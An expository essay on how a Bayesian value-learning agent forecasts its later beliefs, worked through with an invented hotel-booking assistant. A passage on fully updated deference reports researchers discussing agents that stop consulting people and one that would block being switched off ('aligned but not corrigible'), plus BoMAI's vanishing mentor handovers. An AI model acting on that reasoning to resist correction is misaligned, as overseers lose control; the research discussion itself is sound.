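# How an agent forecasts its own future certainty about human values

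## What a learner can and cannot expect about its own later beliefs

Value learning is the study of artificial agents that use evidence to work out what people want, instead of following a goal fully specified by a programmer. Such an agent treats human values as a fact it does not yet know and keeps a list of hypotheses about them. Each hypothesis is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome according to how much people value it. The agent assigns each hypothesis a probability and revises these probabilities as people answer questions, make choices or object to what it does. The spread of the probabilities is the agent's value uncertainty.

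An agent's probabilities before it receives a piece of evidence are its prior, and its probabilities afterwards are its posterior. If the agent updates by conditionalization, its posterior for each hypothesis is the probability it had already given that hypothesis conditional on the evidence it then received. Its prior and this rule therefore determine in advance what it will believe after any evidence it might see. An agent that knows it updates this way can list the possible evidence, work out what it would believe after each item, and so form beliefs about its own later beliefs.

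These forecasts can affect how the agent treats people now. An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to defer to them, either by proposing an action and letting a person approve or stop it, or by accepting being switched off. The value of deferring depends on how unsure the agent is, so an agent that expects to become surer may also expect to need people's approval less. Fairly elementary probability theory determines how much of this the agent can coherently expect.

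### One question to Alice

In an invented example, an assistant books hotel rooms for a woman named Alice. It is 80% sure that she prefers quiet to a low price and 20% sure that she prefers the reverse. It can ask her, but she sometimes answers in a hurry, so it assumes that her answer is right 80% of the time, whichever preference she has.

A "yes" has probability 0.68. Alice could prefer quiet and answer correctly (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), or prefer a low price and answer wrongly (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). A "yes" therefore raises the assistant's belief that she prefers quiet to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. A "no" has probability 0.32, split evenly between the case where she prefers quiet and answers wrongly (0.16) and the case where she prefers a low price and answers correctly (0.16), so it lowers that belief to 0.5.

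The assistant thus thinks its belief that Alice likes quiet is more than twice as likely to rise as to fall. But it does not expect to become more convinced on average, because the fall would be larger (0.30) than the rise (0.14). Weighted by their probabilities, the two posteriors average 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, the same belief it started with.

### Why the average cannot move

The numbers were not chosen to make this happen. Let H be the hypothesis that Alice prefers quiet, let E be the answer "yes", and read P(H | E) as the probability of H given E. The law of total probability gives

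P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

In the last line, the left-hand side is the prior, and the right-hand side is the average of the possible posteriors, each weighted by the probability of the answer that would produce it. The derivation uses nothing specific to Alice or hotels, and it works for any number of possible answers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, named this result conservation of expected evidence in an August 2007 post, which the forum LessWrong later reran as *[SEQ RERUN] Conservation of Expected Evidence*. LessWrong's entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* also lists two older names that statisticians use, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. According to that entry, anyone who can foresee an update in a particular direction should make the update now. If the assistant expected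 to be more confident about quiet after asking her, it would already have grounds for the extra confidence, and 80% would be the wrong figure for its present belief.

The assistant can therefore choose how severely a question tests its theory about Alice, but it cannot choose a question in order to confirm the theory. The table varies only the reliability of her answers. Its last column gives the expected variance, a measure of remaining uncertainty discussed below.

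| Alice's answers are right | Chance of "yes" | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" | Average belief | Expected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.118 |
| 90% of the time | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.075 |
| always | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.000 |

A better question throws the possible posteriors further apart. Their average stays at 0.8 throughout.

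The proof assumes that the average uses the assistant's own probabilities for what Alice will say, and that the assistant will update by conditionalization. It does not cover an agent that doubts its own updating or its model of her answers.

### From one question to many

Suppose that the assistant asks again, and that Alice's errors are independent from one answer to the next. Whatever she said the first time, the posterior from that answer is now the prior for the next, and the same two lines apply to it. Write p(n) for the belief after n answers. Then

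expected value of p(n+1), given the first n answers = p(n)

A quantity that behaves like this is called a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything known so far, is its present value. The assistant can apply this step repeatedly to conclude that its expected belief after a hundred questions is also 0.8. The calculation for two questions is short enough to do by hand. Two "yes" answers (probability 0.52) raise the belief to about 0.985, one of each (0.32) returns it to 0.8, and two "no" answers (0.16) lower it to 0.2. The weighted average is 0.512 + 0.256 + 0.032 = 0.8.

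A martingale, a term from gambling, is the standard model of a fair game, in which knowing the past rounds gives a player no reason to expect a gain or loss on the next. The mathematics is much older than Yudkowsky's phrase. *Doob at Lyon* (Locker, 2009) traces it to the probabilist Paul Lévy, who showed in 1936 that the probability of an event equals the average of the values that probability will take once some other variable becomes known. Jean Ville introduced the term "martingale" in his 1939 thesis. Joseph Doob worked out the general theory in 1940, still without the name, and in a 1948 lecture at Lyon he applied it to the problem the assistant faces, estimating an unknown quantity from a prior and a series of observations.

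### What a person who knows the answer could predict

Learning raises the assistant's belief in the true hypothesis on average, where the average is over the evidence that hypothesis would produce. The assistant can't take this average because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true. It has to average over all the hypotheses, weighted by its current beliefs, so the martingale property still holds and its expected future belief in each hypothesis equals its current belief.

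*Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott, 2022) distinguishes two ways of averaging over future data. Under the learner's own forecast, which weights each hypothesis's forecast by its prior probability, the posterior of any hypothesis is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next observation equals its current value. If the average is taken under the true hypothesis's forecast instead, the posterior of that hypothesis is expected to rise or stay level with each observation.

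Alice's sister might know for certain that Alice prefers quiet. She would then expect a "yes" with probability 0.8, and so expect the assistant's belief that Alice prefers quiet to end up at 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.85. If she instead knew that Alice prefers a low price, she would expect that belief to fall to about 0.59. The assistant gives these two situations probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so its own expectation is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.59, or about 0.8, which is its current belief. An onlooker with better information can therefore coherently predict which way the assistant's belief will move, but the assistant can't make the same prediction without that information.

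Even for the onlooker, the claim that "learning leads towards the truth" needs qualifying when there are more than two hypotheses, because belief in a false one can then rise on average, as Hart and Rinott point out. In an extended version of the hotel case, the assistant gives equal probability to Alice wanting quiet, a garden view or a low price. Garden rooms are mostly quiet, so Alice says "yes" to the question about quiet 70% of the time if she wants the view, compared with 80% if she wants quiet and 20% if she wants a low price. If she wants the view, the assistant's belief in quiet rises on average from 0.33 to about 0.38. Hart and Rinott found that the expected belief in a false hypothesis can fall and rise again many times as data accumulate, even with simple repeated coin tosses. They also proved that, for a wide class of models, it declines steadily from some point on.

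### The part that can be forecast

The direction of the next update is closed to the assistant. The size of its later uncertainty is partly open to it. For a yes-or-no fact held with probability p, the usual measure of uncertainty is the variance p × (1 − p), which is zero at certainty and peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. At 80% the assistant's variance is 0.16. The law of total variance splits that figure in two:

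variance now = expected variance after the answer + variance of the posterior belief

In Alice's case, a "yes" would leave a variance of about 0.055 and a "no" would leave 0.25. Weighted by 0.68 and 0.32, these average about 0.118. The remaining 0.042 of the present variance is the variance of the updated belief, which will be either 0.94 or 0.5. Because a variance cannot be negative, the expected later variance can never exceed the present one, which makes the variance a supermartingale. The expected later variance equals the present one only when no possible answer would change the belief.

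The equation also shows why the two forecasts are consistent. The assistant expects its uncertainty to fall by exactly as much as it expects its belief to vary around 0.8, so it can expect to become more certain without knowing which conclusion it will reach.

### Answers that leave the agent less sure

The assistant can expect its variance to fall, but the fall is not guaranteed. In 32% of cases, Alice says "no" and the variance rises from 0.16 to 0.25. This rise is not an error. The assistant leaned towards quiet and then heard evidence against it, so it has more reason to check with her than it had before it asked.

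Cook (2026), in *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?*, worked out when a new observation can raise the variance in a common statistical model. The model applies if the assistant is estimating the share of Alice's trips on which she would take the quiet room, rather than answering a yes-or-no question about her. A beta distribution describes beliefs about such a proportion with two numbers, a and b, which act roughly like counts of past trips on which she did and did not choose quiet. Each further quiet choice adds one to a. Cook proved that a quiet choice must lower the variance if b is at most twice a, meaning the odds against that choice were no worse than two to one. For any b, a quiet choice raises the variance if a is small enough. With a = 1 and b = 9, the assistant expects quiet on about one trip in ten, and a single quiet choice raises its variance from about 0.0082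 to 0.0124. Before the trip, the expected variance is still lower than the present one, at about 0.0074, because there is a nine-in-ten chance that she won't choose quiet, which would lower the variance.

The post *Adding more information can make the variance go up (depending on your model)* (2011), on a statistics blog, also says that posterior variance falls in expectation but can rise in particular cases. It claims that the variance can only fall in the binomial model, which Cook analysed, but a reader correctly disputes this in the comments. Someone who starts with no leaning and sees three successes has a variance of 2/75, and three failures after that raise it to 2/72. A comment under Cook's post offers a rule of thumb for small updates, that uncertainty rises when the evidence pulls towards the longer tail of the learner's distribution. The rule also gives the right answer in Alice's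 case, although that update is not small. At 80% the longer tail is on the side of a low price, and a "no" pulls in that direction.

Some models rule out such surprises. Suppose the assistant wants to know how many extra euros Alice would pay for quiet, and its belief is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 20 with a variance of 100. She names a figure, and the assistant assumes that the error in it is also normal, with a variance of 100. The posterior variance will then be 50 whatever figure she names. As Cook notes for this model, an unlikely observation moves the estimate further than a likely one but has the same effect on the variance. The assistant therefore knows in advance exactly how uncertain it will be, but it cannot predict whether its estimate will rise or fall. Its forecast of that estimate is a normal distribution centred on 20 with a variance of 50.

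### The long run

If Alice keeps answering, the expected variance can fall to zero. Doob showed this in the Lyon lecture, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. The observations must be independent once the true hypothesis is fixed, and different hypotheses must predict different patterns of data. Under these conditions, the learner assigns probability 1 to its posterior converging on the truth. The assistant should therefore be certain that enough independent answers will bring its probability for quiet arbitrarily close to 1 or 0. It should assign an 80% chance to ending up sure of quiet and a 20% chance to ending up sure of a low price, so its expected future probability for quiet is still 0.8.

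The theorem's guarantee holds only "by the learner's own lights". It covers a set of hypotheses to which the prior gives probability 1, and it guarantees nothing outside that set. Critics have objected that this makes the guarantee hollow, since a prior that puts all its probability on a single point satisfies the theorem and fails everywhere else. Miller replies that a well-chosen prior makes the exceptions negligible in many practical models, though he concedes that one cannot tell whether any given hypothesis is an exception. For example, an assistant that began with probability 1 that Alice wanted a quiet room would meet every condition of the theorem, but if she wanted a cheap room instead, its belief would not change however many times she answered "no".

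## An assistant that keeps asking questions: how much certainty it can expect

Alice's assistant is 80% sure that she prefers quiet, and it assumes that each of her answers is right 80% of the time. It expects one answer to cut the variance of its belief from 0.16 to about 0.118, and it expects each further answer to cut the variance again. These expected cuts cannot add up to more than 0.16, the variance before the first question.

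### Learning measured in bits

Variance works well for a yes-or-no fact. For longer lists of hypotheses the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. To compute it, multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, add the results and change the sign:

entropy = − Σ p × log₂ p

Entropy is measured in bits. It is zero for certainty, one bit for two equally likely hypotheses, and ten bits for 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. The assistant's 80/20 belief has an entropy of 0.722 bits.

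The statistician Dennis Lindley used entropy in 1956 to measure what an experiment teaches. As Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) sets out, he subtracted the entropy after the data from the entropy before. Someone who is still planning the experiment does not know the data, so Lindley then averaged over the possible results:

expected information gain = entropy now − expected entropy after the answer

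A "yes" from Alice would leave the assistant with 0.323 bits of entropy, and a "no" would leave it with 1 bit. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.68 and 0.32, these average 0.539 bits, so the first question has an expected gain of about 0.18 bits.

The same average can be calculated with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is the sum, over all hypotheses, of the posterior times the logarithm of posterior over prior. The divergence is 0.117 bits for a "yes" and 0.322 for a "no", and the weighted average is again 0.182. For a single answer, the two formulas can give very different results. A "no" raises the entropy by 0.278 bits, so it provides negative information by Lindley's subtraction, but it is the more informative of the two answers by the divergence. The averages match because the difference between the formulas is a sum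 of terms proportional to (prior − posterior), and each term averages zero by conservation of expected evidence.

Neither formula rewards mere unpredictability. If Alice answered by tossing a coin, the assistant could not predict her answer, but hearing it would not change the assistant's belief, so its expected gain would be zero. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) designed an agent whose only goal is to gather information and showed that it does not treat noise as information.

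### The budget

Write H₀ for the entropy at the start and Hₙ for the entropy after n answers. As seen from the start, the first question has an expected gain of H₀ minus the expected H₁, the second has the expected H₁ minus the expected H₂, and so on. When the assistant adds these up, every middle term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is

total expected gain from n questions = H₀ − expected Hₙ

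Entropy is never negative, so the total cannot exceed H₀. The assistant can therefore learn at most 0.722 bits about Alice's preference. The table follows her answers through twenty questions. Its last two columns show the same calculation with variance instead of entropy.

| Answers so far | Expected entropy left (bits) | Total expected gain (bits) | Expected variance left | Total expected squared movement |
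|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.722 | 0 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.182 | 0.118 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.406 | 0.316 | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.309 | 0.413 | 0.064 | 0.096 |
| 5 | 0.182 | 0.540 | 0.037 | 0.123 |
| 10 | 0.051 | 0.671 | 0.010 | 0.150 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.718 | 0.001 | 0.159 |

The first question provides a quarter of the 0.722 bits that the assistant can expect to gain in total, and the first five provide three quarters. The 0.722-bit limit would be the same if the assistant varied its wording, chose each question based on the last answer, or watched what Alice books instead of asking. Better questions would only provide the information sooner. However many questions the assistant asks, on average no more than about 14 can have an expected gain of 0.05 bits or more, because 0.722 / 0.05 is about 14.4.

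An agent with infinitely many hypotheses also needs a prior with finite entropy, because the entropy of a prior over an infinite list can be infinite. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) addresses this problem for an agent called Inq, which considers every environment that a computer program could generate. The paper gives each environment a prior probability that shrinks with the length of its shortest program, slightly faster than the standard choice, so that the entropy is finite.

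### How far the belief itself can travel

The last column of the table adds up squared changes of belief. A move from 0.8 to 0.5, for example, adds 0.3 squared, or 0.09. The economics paper *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) showed that for anyone who updates by conditionalization, the expected total of these squares equals the expected fall in p × (1 − p). The equality holds over any period and for any process that generates the evidence.

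The proof takes one line of algebra. Let p be the belief now and q the belief after the next answer. Then

(squared movement) − (fall in variance) = (2p − 1) × (p − q)

The first factor on the right is known now, and the second averages zero because the belief is a martingale. In Alice's case, a "yes" moves the belief by a squared distance of 0.020 and lowers the variance by 0.105, so the squared movement is 0.085 less than the reduction in variance. A "no" moves the belief by a squared distance of 0.09 and raises the variance by 0.09, so the squared movement is 0.18 more than the reduction, which is negative here. These differences cancel when weighted by their probabilities, 0.68 for "yes" and 0.32 for "no". For the first question, the expected squared movement and the expected reduction in variance are both 0.042.

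If the questioning ends in certainty, all of the starting variance is eliminated, so the assistant's expected movement over its entire life is 0.16. A particular run may show much more movement, but because movement is never negative and averages 0.16, it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 3.2. An assistant that swung between 0.8 and 0.5 thirty-six times would pass that figure, and an onlooker who knew nothing about hotels or Alice would have grounds to doubt that it was updating properly. For a starting belief of one half, the same reasoning gives a cutoff of 5, which Augenblick and Rabin tightened to 2.69. In a single run, very little movement is not evidence of improper updating, since an assistant that started at 80% and was right may never have had reason to move far.

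Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters who gave running probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters failed it, because their beliefs moved about 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Those who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movement nearly matched the fall in uncertainty once the two economists had removed very fast fluctuations. In their model, people's beliefs move too much for the certainty they gain if they give too little weight to what they already believed or too much to the latest signal, and too little if they do the opposite.

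The test works only for a quantity with a known scale. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so the belief alone determines the variance. An estimate of how many extra euros Alice would pay for quiet has no such limits. The expected squared movement of that estimate still equals the expected fall in variance, but someone who sees only the estimates cannot tell whether they have moved too much, because any sequence of estimates is likely under some process.

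Entropy pairs with divergence as variance does with squared movement. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, explain such pairs by tying each measure to a decision. They call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the expected loss from not knowing the fact in some decision problem, and a measure of information valid if it equals the value of the news in some such problem. Variance, for example, is the expected loss of an agent that must name a number and is penalized by the square of its error. For entropy, the statistician José Bernardo showed that choosing an experiment for its expected information is a special case of choosing it for its expected utility, given a suitable set of decisions and a reasonable restriction on the utility function. Neither variance nor entropy gives the value of asking in the hotel case, which depends on how bad a wrong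 booking would be for Alice.

### Uncertainty without expected gain

An agent that is very unsure of its reward function, but does not believe that any future observation will change its mind, will act exactly like an agent that is certain of one reward function, the average of all its hypotheses weighted by their probabilities. AI safety researcher Michael Cohen makes this argument in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, under the username michaelcohen (2023 is the date the forum shows, although the replies are from about 2019). The post, *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, questions the view, common among people who work on AI safety, that an agent will act cautiously as long as it is unsure what people want.

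In the example of the coin-tossing Alice, the assistant's entropy stays at 0.722 bits permanently, so it has no reason to ask her anything. It always books the room that is better on an 80/20 average. Cohen concluded that the intuition about caution is really about expected information gain, because an agent holds back when it expects to know more about its goal later. He suggested that anyone with a safety idea based on uncertainty should try replacing "uncertainty" with "expected information gain" and check whether the idea still works.

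Cohen then wrote that the expected gain from what the agent actually does (its "on-policy" gain) "goes to 0 pretty fast", citing a theorem. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the theorem showed the gain going to 0 but not how fast. Cohen conceded this, but said he believed that the gains add up to a finite total with probability 1, even when the agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead each time. He thought they must therefore shrink faster than 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far.

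Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, proved such a total for gains measured one step ahead. Under the agent's own forecast it is the budget, H₀. They also bounded it under the true hypothesis, which is what an onlooker like Alice's sister would use. If the agent's list includes the truth and its prior has finite entropy, the average total is at most

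H₀ ÷ (prior probability of the true hypothesis)

and the expected gain at each step tends to zero with probability 1. The division is there because a learner that gave the truth little weight may get data it thought unlikely, and such data can take it through a long period of doubt in which every question is worth a good deal. For Alice the bound is 0.90 bits if she prefers quiet and 3.61 if she prefers a low price. The exact averages, for an assistant that goes on asking for ever, are about 0.59 and 1.25. In the second case the belief has to travel down from 0.8 past 0.5, where the next question has an expected gain of 0.278 bits, the highest it can have. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, the two averages give 0.722 again.

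The bound is loose for long lists. With a thousand equally likely reward functions, it allows nearly 10,000 bits. Lattimore and colleagues have a tighter bound for finite lists with equal priors, which allows about 564 bits in this case.

A finite total supports most of Cohen's reply. Looking m answers ahead counts each answer's gain at most m times, so those sums are also finite. But a finite total doesn't by itself show that the gains shrink "faster than 1/t", because a series with a finite sum can still contain terms larger than 1/t at ever longer intervals. If the terms never rise, they do shrink that fast. The assistant's gains as forecast from the start never rise. They begin at 0.182, 0.133 and 0.097, and all the gains after the twentieth question add up to 0.004. In an actual run the gains can rise. For example, a first "no" raises the value of the next question from 0.182 to 0.278.

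### Whether the vanishing gain matters

Shah agreed with Cohen's main point but kept the older phrase. He wrote that he talks about uncertainty because that is what a programmer changes, replacing a single reward function in the code with a distribution over reward functions. This change matters only while the agent still has something to learn.

Wei Dai, a third contributor, pointed to two earlier attempts to get safe behaviour out of uncertainty about values, neither of which seemed promising to him. One concerns fully updated deference, the argument that once an agent has learned all it can about what people want, it has no reason left to let them correct it. Shah did not find this very worrying. If the agent's list of reward functions included the true one, and the agent correctly interpreted people's behaviour as evidence, he would be content for it to maximize expected value by its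 own estimates, even though it would then stop people from switching it off. He called such an agent "aligned but not corrigible", meaning that it would do what people want but would not accept correction. He doubted that either condition would hold. It seemed hard to write a list sure to include the truth, and the programmer has to choose the rule that links behaviour to values, with no fact about the world to check it against.

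Cohen thought the second difficulty might not be prohibitive, but he added that the agent must have a good grasp of the true reward function by the time it has stopped learning much. He suggested this might amount to requiring that the evidence identify the best policy. Shah found that too strong, since a household robot need not discover the ideal cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly. They agreed that some such condition is needed but disagreed about how close the agent must come to the best policy.

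*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) also describes a theoretical agent, BoMAI, that uses expected gain to decide when to hand over to a human mentor. At the start of each episode, BoMAI estimates how much it would learn about the world and about how the mentor acts if the mentor chose every action in that episode. It then hands over with a probability proportional to this estimate, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose an assistant used the same rule to decide whether to consult Alice, multiplying its expected gain in bits by 4. It would ask its first question with probability 0.73. The probability would then fall to 0.26 after a "yes" or rise to 1 after a "no".

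Cohen and his co-authors proved that the squares of BoMAI's handover probabilities have a finite expected sum. The agent can learn about the mentor only in episodes where it hands over control, so its expected information gain from an episode is at least the probability of a handover times the expected gain if one happens. The handover probability is proportional to that conditional gain, so the product is proportional to the square of the probability. Because the total expected gain is finite, the expected sum of these squares is finite too. The probability of consulting the mentor therefore goes to zero. The same is true of the agent in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), whose deferring also depends on expected gain.

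Cohen and colleagues count the decline as an advantage. Many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor, and the owners could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with the results. The decline does not undermine their safety argument, which rests on other features, chiefly a sealed room that keeps BoMAI from affecting the outside world until the episode is over and it can no longer gain any reward it cares about. The theorem would not be reassuring for an agent whose good conduct depended on consulting people.

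### What endless data would settle

A vanishing gain is harmless if it vanishes because the agent has learned what there was to learn. Lévy's zero-one law gives a condition under which the agent can expect this. If the complete, endless record of data would settle a statement, the agent's prior gives probability 1 that its belief in the statement will tend to 1 if the statement is true and to 0 if it is false.

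The law has weaker assumptions than Doob's theorem, which requires observations to be independent once the true hypothesis is fixed. Here, Alice's answers may depend on her mood, the season or everything she has said before. Statements of the required kind include "she will say 'no' infinitely often" and "in the long run she says 'yes' on more than half her trips". In the basic hotel case, her preference also qualifies, because the long-run share of "yes" answers would reveal it.

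If even the endless record would not be enough to determine whether a statement is true, the agent can be certain only that its probability for the statement will settle on some value. That value is the probability it would assign if it could read the whole record at once.

Suppose the assistant has three hypotheses about Alice, with probabilities in parentheses. She may prefer quiet (0.5), want a low price because she likes to save money (0.3), or want a low price because she likes her employer to see small bills (0.2). The last two lead to the same answers to every question the assistant will ever ask, and to the same bookings. They have different implications only in cases that never arise in its data, such as a cash refund that the employer would not see.

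Each answer multiplies the probabilities of the two low-price hypotheses by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at three to two for ever. The assistant can forecast its final state completely:

| Where the endless answers point | Chance | Quiet | Saving money | Small bills for the employer | Entropy left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low price | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.971 |

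The averages are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, because they must match the assistant's starting probabilities. Half the time the assistant ends certain, and half the time it stays at 0.6 and 0.4. It starts with an entropy of 1.485 bits and expects to end with half of 0.971, or 0.485. However many questions it asks, it can expect to gain at most one bit of information, which distinguishes quiet from a low price.

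A lemma in the work on Inq shows why the gain stops there. Cohen and colleagues proved that the expected gain equals the average divergence between each hypothesis's forecast of the data and the agent's overall forecast, weighted by the agent's belief in each hypothesis. When every hypothesis the agent still considers possible predicts the same data, the divergences are zero and so is the gain. An expected gain of zero can therefore mean either that the assistant has become sure of quiet or that it is stuck at 0.6 and 0.4.

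The stuck assistant is a less artificial example of Cohen's agent than the one with the coin-tossing Alice. It has nearly a full bit of uncertainty about what Alice values, knows that nothing will reduce it, and acts on a 60/40 average that comes entirely from its prior. This does her no harm in ordinary bookings, since the cheap room is the right choice under both hypotheses, and Shah's remark about the cleaning robot applies. It would become a problem if a hotel offered the refund. Because more answers of the old kind would be useless, someone who foresaw that offer could help by giving the assistant a new kind of evidence, for instance by letting it ask about refunds.

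### Is the advance certainty arrogant?

Like Doob's theorem, Lévy's law shows only that Bayesian agents (those that start from a prior and update by conditionalization) are certain they will converge to the truth, not that they will. Nielsen's *Essays on Learning and Induction* (2019) traces criticism of this gap through Clark Glymour and John Earman to Gordon Belot.

Belot went further in *Bayesian Orgulity*, published in *Philosophy of Science* in 2013 ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). He argued that the certainty is a defect, because it makes a kind of arrogance compulsory for every rational agent. Suppose the assistant considers the hypothesis that from some trip onwards Alice will say "yes" every time. Suppose also that it is open-minded, meaning that whatever she has said so far, some further answers would bring its belief in the hypothesis above one half and others would bring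 it below. Alice could then say "yes" until the belief passes one half, answer irregularly until it drops below, and repeat this forever. The assistant's belief would never settle, although the complete record would make the hypothesis plainly false.

Belot showed that the sequences on which an open-minded agent fails are typical in a topological sense, meaning that the sequences on which it succeeds form a negligible set. Yet the agent must assign probability zero to the whole set of failures. Belot objects that the theory forbids an agent to doubt its own success, when a reasonable learner should be allowed some doubt.

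Adam Elga replied in *Bayesian Humility*, published in the same journal in 2016. The proofs of convergence assume countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Some Bayesians, following Bruno de Finetti, require this only for finite lists. Elga pointed out that Belot's argument does not work against them, since they may count even extreme humility as rational.

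A variant of Alice shows how doubt can persist under the weaker rule. The assistant gives probability one half to her tossing a fair coin for ever, and one half to her tossing it until some trip N and then saying "yes" every time after that. It has no idea what N is, so it gives probability zero to each particular number but probability one to N being some number. Countable additivity forbids this, because an endless list of zeros adds up to zero, but finite additivity allows it. After any finite number of answers, the assistant is still certain that trip N, if there is one, lies ahead. Both hypotheses have therefore fitted the record equally well, and its belief is still one half. The assistant is certain that it will never find out which is true, although the endless record would settle the question.

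Giving up countable additivity allows such cases but doesn't make them inevitable. In one chapter of his dissertation, Nielsen works out when learners who obey only finite additivity converge to the truth. In another, he looks for a guarantee that holds in every case, not just with probability 1. He finds that a learner's probabilities are sure to settle only if the evidence it learns never has an arbitrarily small prior probability, a requirement he expects many people to find unacceptable. Alice's assistant cannot meet it, since the probability of any exact record of her answers shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

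*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, by Jessi Cisewski and four co-authors (*Philosophy of Science*, 2018), defends the standard theory, mainly against Belot's topological measure of size. By that measure, in a typical sequence of yes-or-no answers, the running share of "yes" answers never settles but keeps swinging back towards 0% and then towards 100%. If modesty meant respecting what is typical in this sense, the assistant would have to hold an extreme opinion before it had asked anything, namely that Alice's answers will show no stable long-run frequency. The paper concludes that this standard of modesty defeats itself. It proposes that credences are modest when they respond to new facts in a way that lets learners with rival opinions come to agree.

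This reply seems to succeed against the topological argument, but it doesn't answer the older complaint, because an agent's certainty that it will converge is still only its own certainty. The dispute matters much less for an assistant with a limited number of questions. The figures for Alice's first twenty answers average over a finite number of possible records, so they hold with or without countable additivity, and so does the ceiling on expected gain. Even the assistant that waits forever for trip N stays within its limit of one bit, since it never expects to gain any information.

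## Two learners with different priors who watch the same person

Cisewski and her co-authors wanted modest credences to let learners with rival opinions come to agree. In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic result on when this happens, for two learners who start from different priors, see the same data and update by conditionalization. The result bears on value learning because an agent that learns from a person's choices may have an overseer, someone who supervises the agent and can correct it. The overseer may see the same choices but have started from different beliefs about the person.

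### The theorem

Let P and Q be the two learners' priors, each a probability measure over endless sequences of observations. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event that has probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. An event can concern the whole sequence, as "the long-run share of heads is 0.7" does. After n observations each learner has a forecast of everything still to come, and the distance between the two forecasts is

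d(n) = the largest value of |P(A | first n observations) − Q(A | first n observations)| over all future events A

Mathematicians call this the total variation distance. It is 0 when the forecasts agree on everything and 1 when one learner is certain of something that the other rules out. Blackwell and Dubins proved that

if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then d(n) tends to 0 with Q-probability one.

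The learner with prior Q is certain that the forecasts will merge, but the learner with prior P might not be. Both are certain if each prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, also interpret the theorem with Q as the process that actually generates the data. Under this interpretation, a learner whose prior gives some probability to everything the process makes possible will eventually predict accurately.

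### A coin that lands heads 70% of the time

Suppose Bob is certain that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 on every toss. Ann does not know the bias and spreads her prior evenly over all values from 0 to 1. The condition fails even though Ann seems more open-minded, because her prior gives probability zero to a long-run share of heads of exactly 0.7, while Bob gives that event probability one. The distance d(n) is therefore 1 before the first toss and stays at 1 after every toss.

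Their forecasts of the next toss still converge. After k heads in n tosses, Ann's probability for heads is (k + 1) / (n + 2). If 70 of the first 100 tosses are heads, this is 0.696, against Bob's 0.7. They also nearly agree about the next ten tosses. Ann gives ten heads in a row a probability of 0.032, and Bob gives it 0.028. They disagree much more about the distant future. Bob is practically certain that heads will make up between 69% and 71% of the next million tosses, while Ann gives this a probability of about 0.17.

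Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer distinguished weak from strong merging in 1994, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture for economists, explains. Weak merging means that forecasts converge over every fixed number of future observations, while strong merging means that d(n) tends to zero.

A small change to Ann's prior turns the weak kind into the strong kind. Suppose she puts 5% on a bias of exactly 0.7 and spreads the other 95% evenly. She now gives every event at least one twentieth of the probability Bob gives it, so she can't give zero to anything he thinks possible, and the theorem applies. The table assumes that exactly 70% of the tosses are heads at each stage.

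| Tosses | Gap on the next toss, even prior | Gap on the whole future, even prior | Gap on the whole future, 5% on exactly 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.00004 | 1 | 0.18 |

The last column is Ann's remaining probability that the bias is something other than 0.7. It falls slowly because biases very close to 0.7 fit the tosses almost as well. A learner with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one is like this second Ann, because it gives the truth positive probability from the start.

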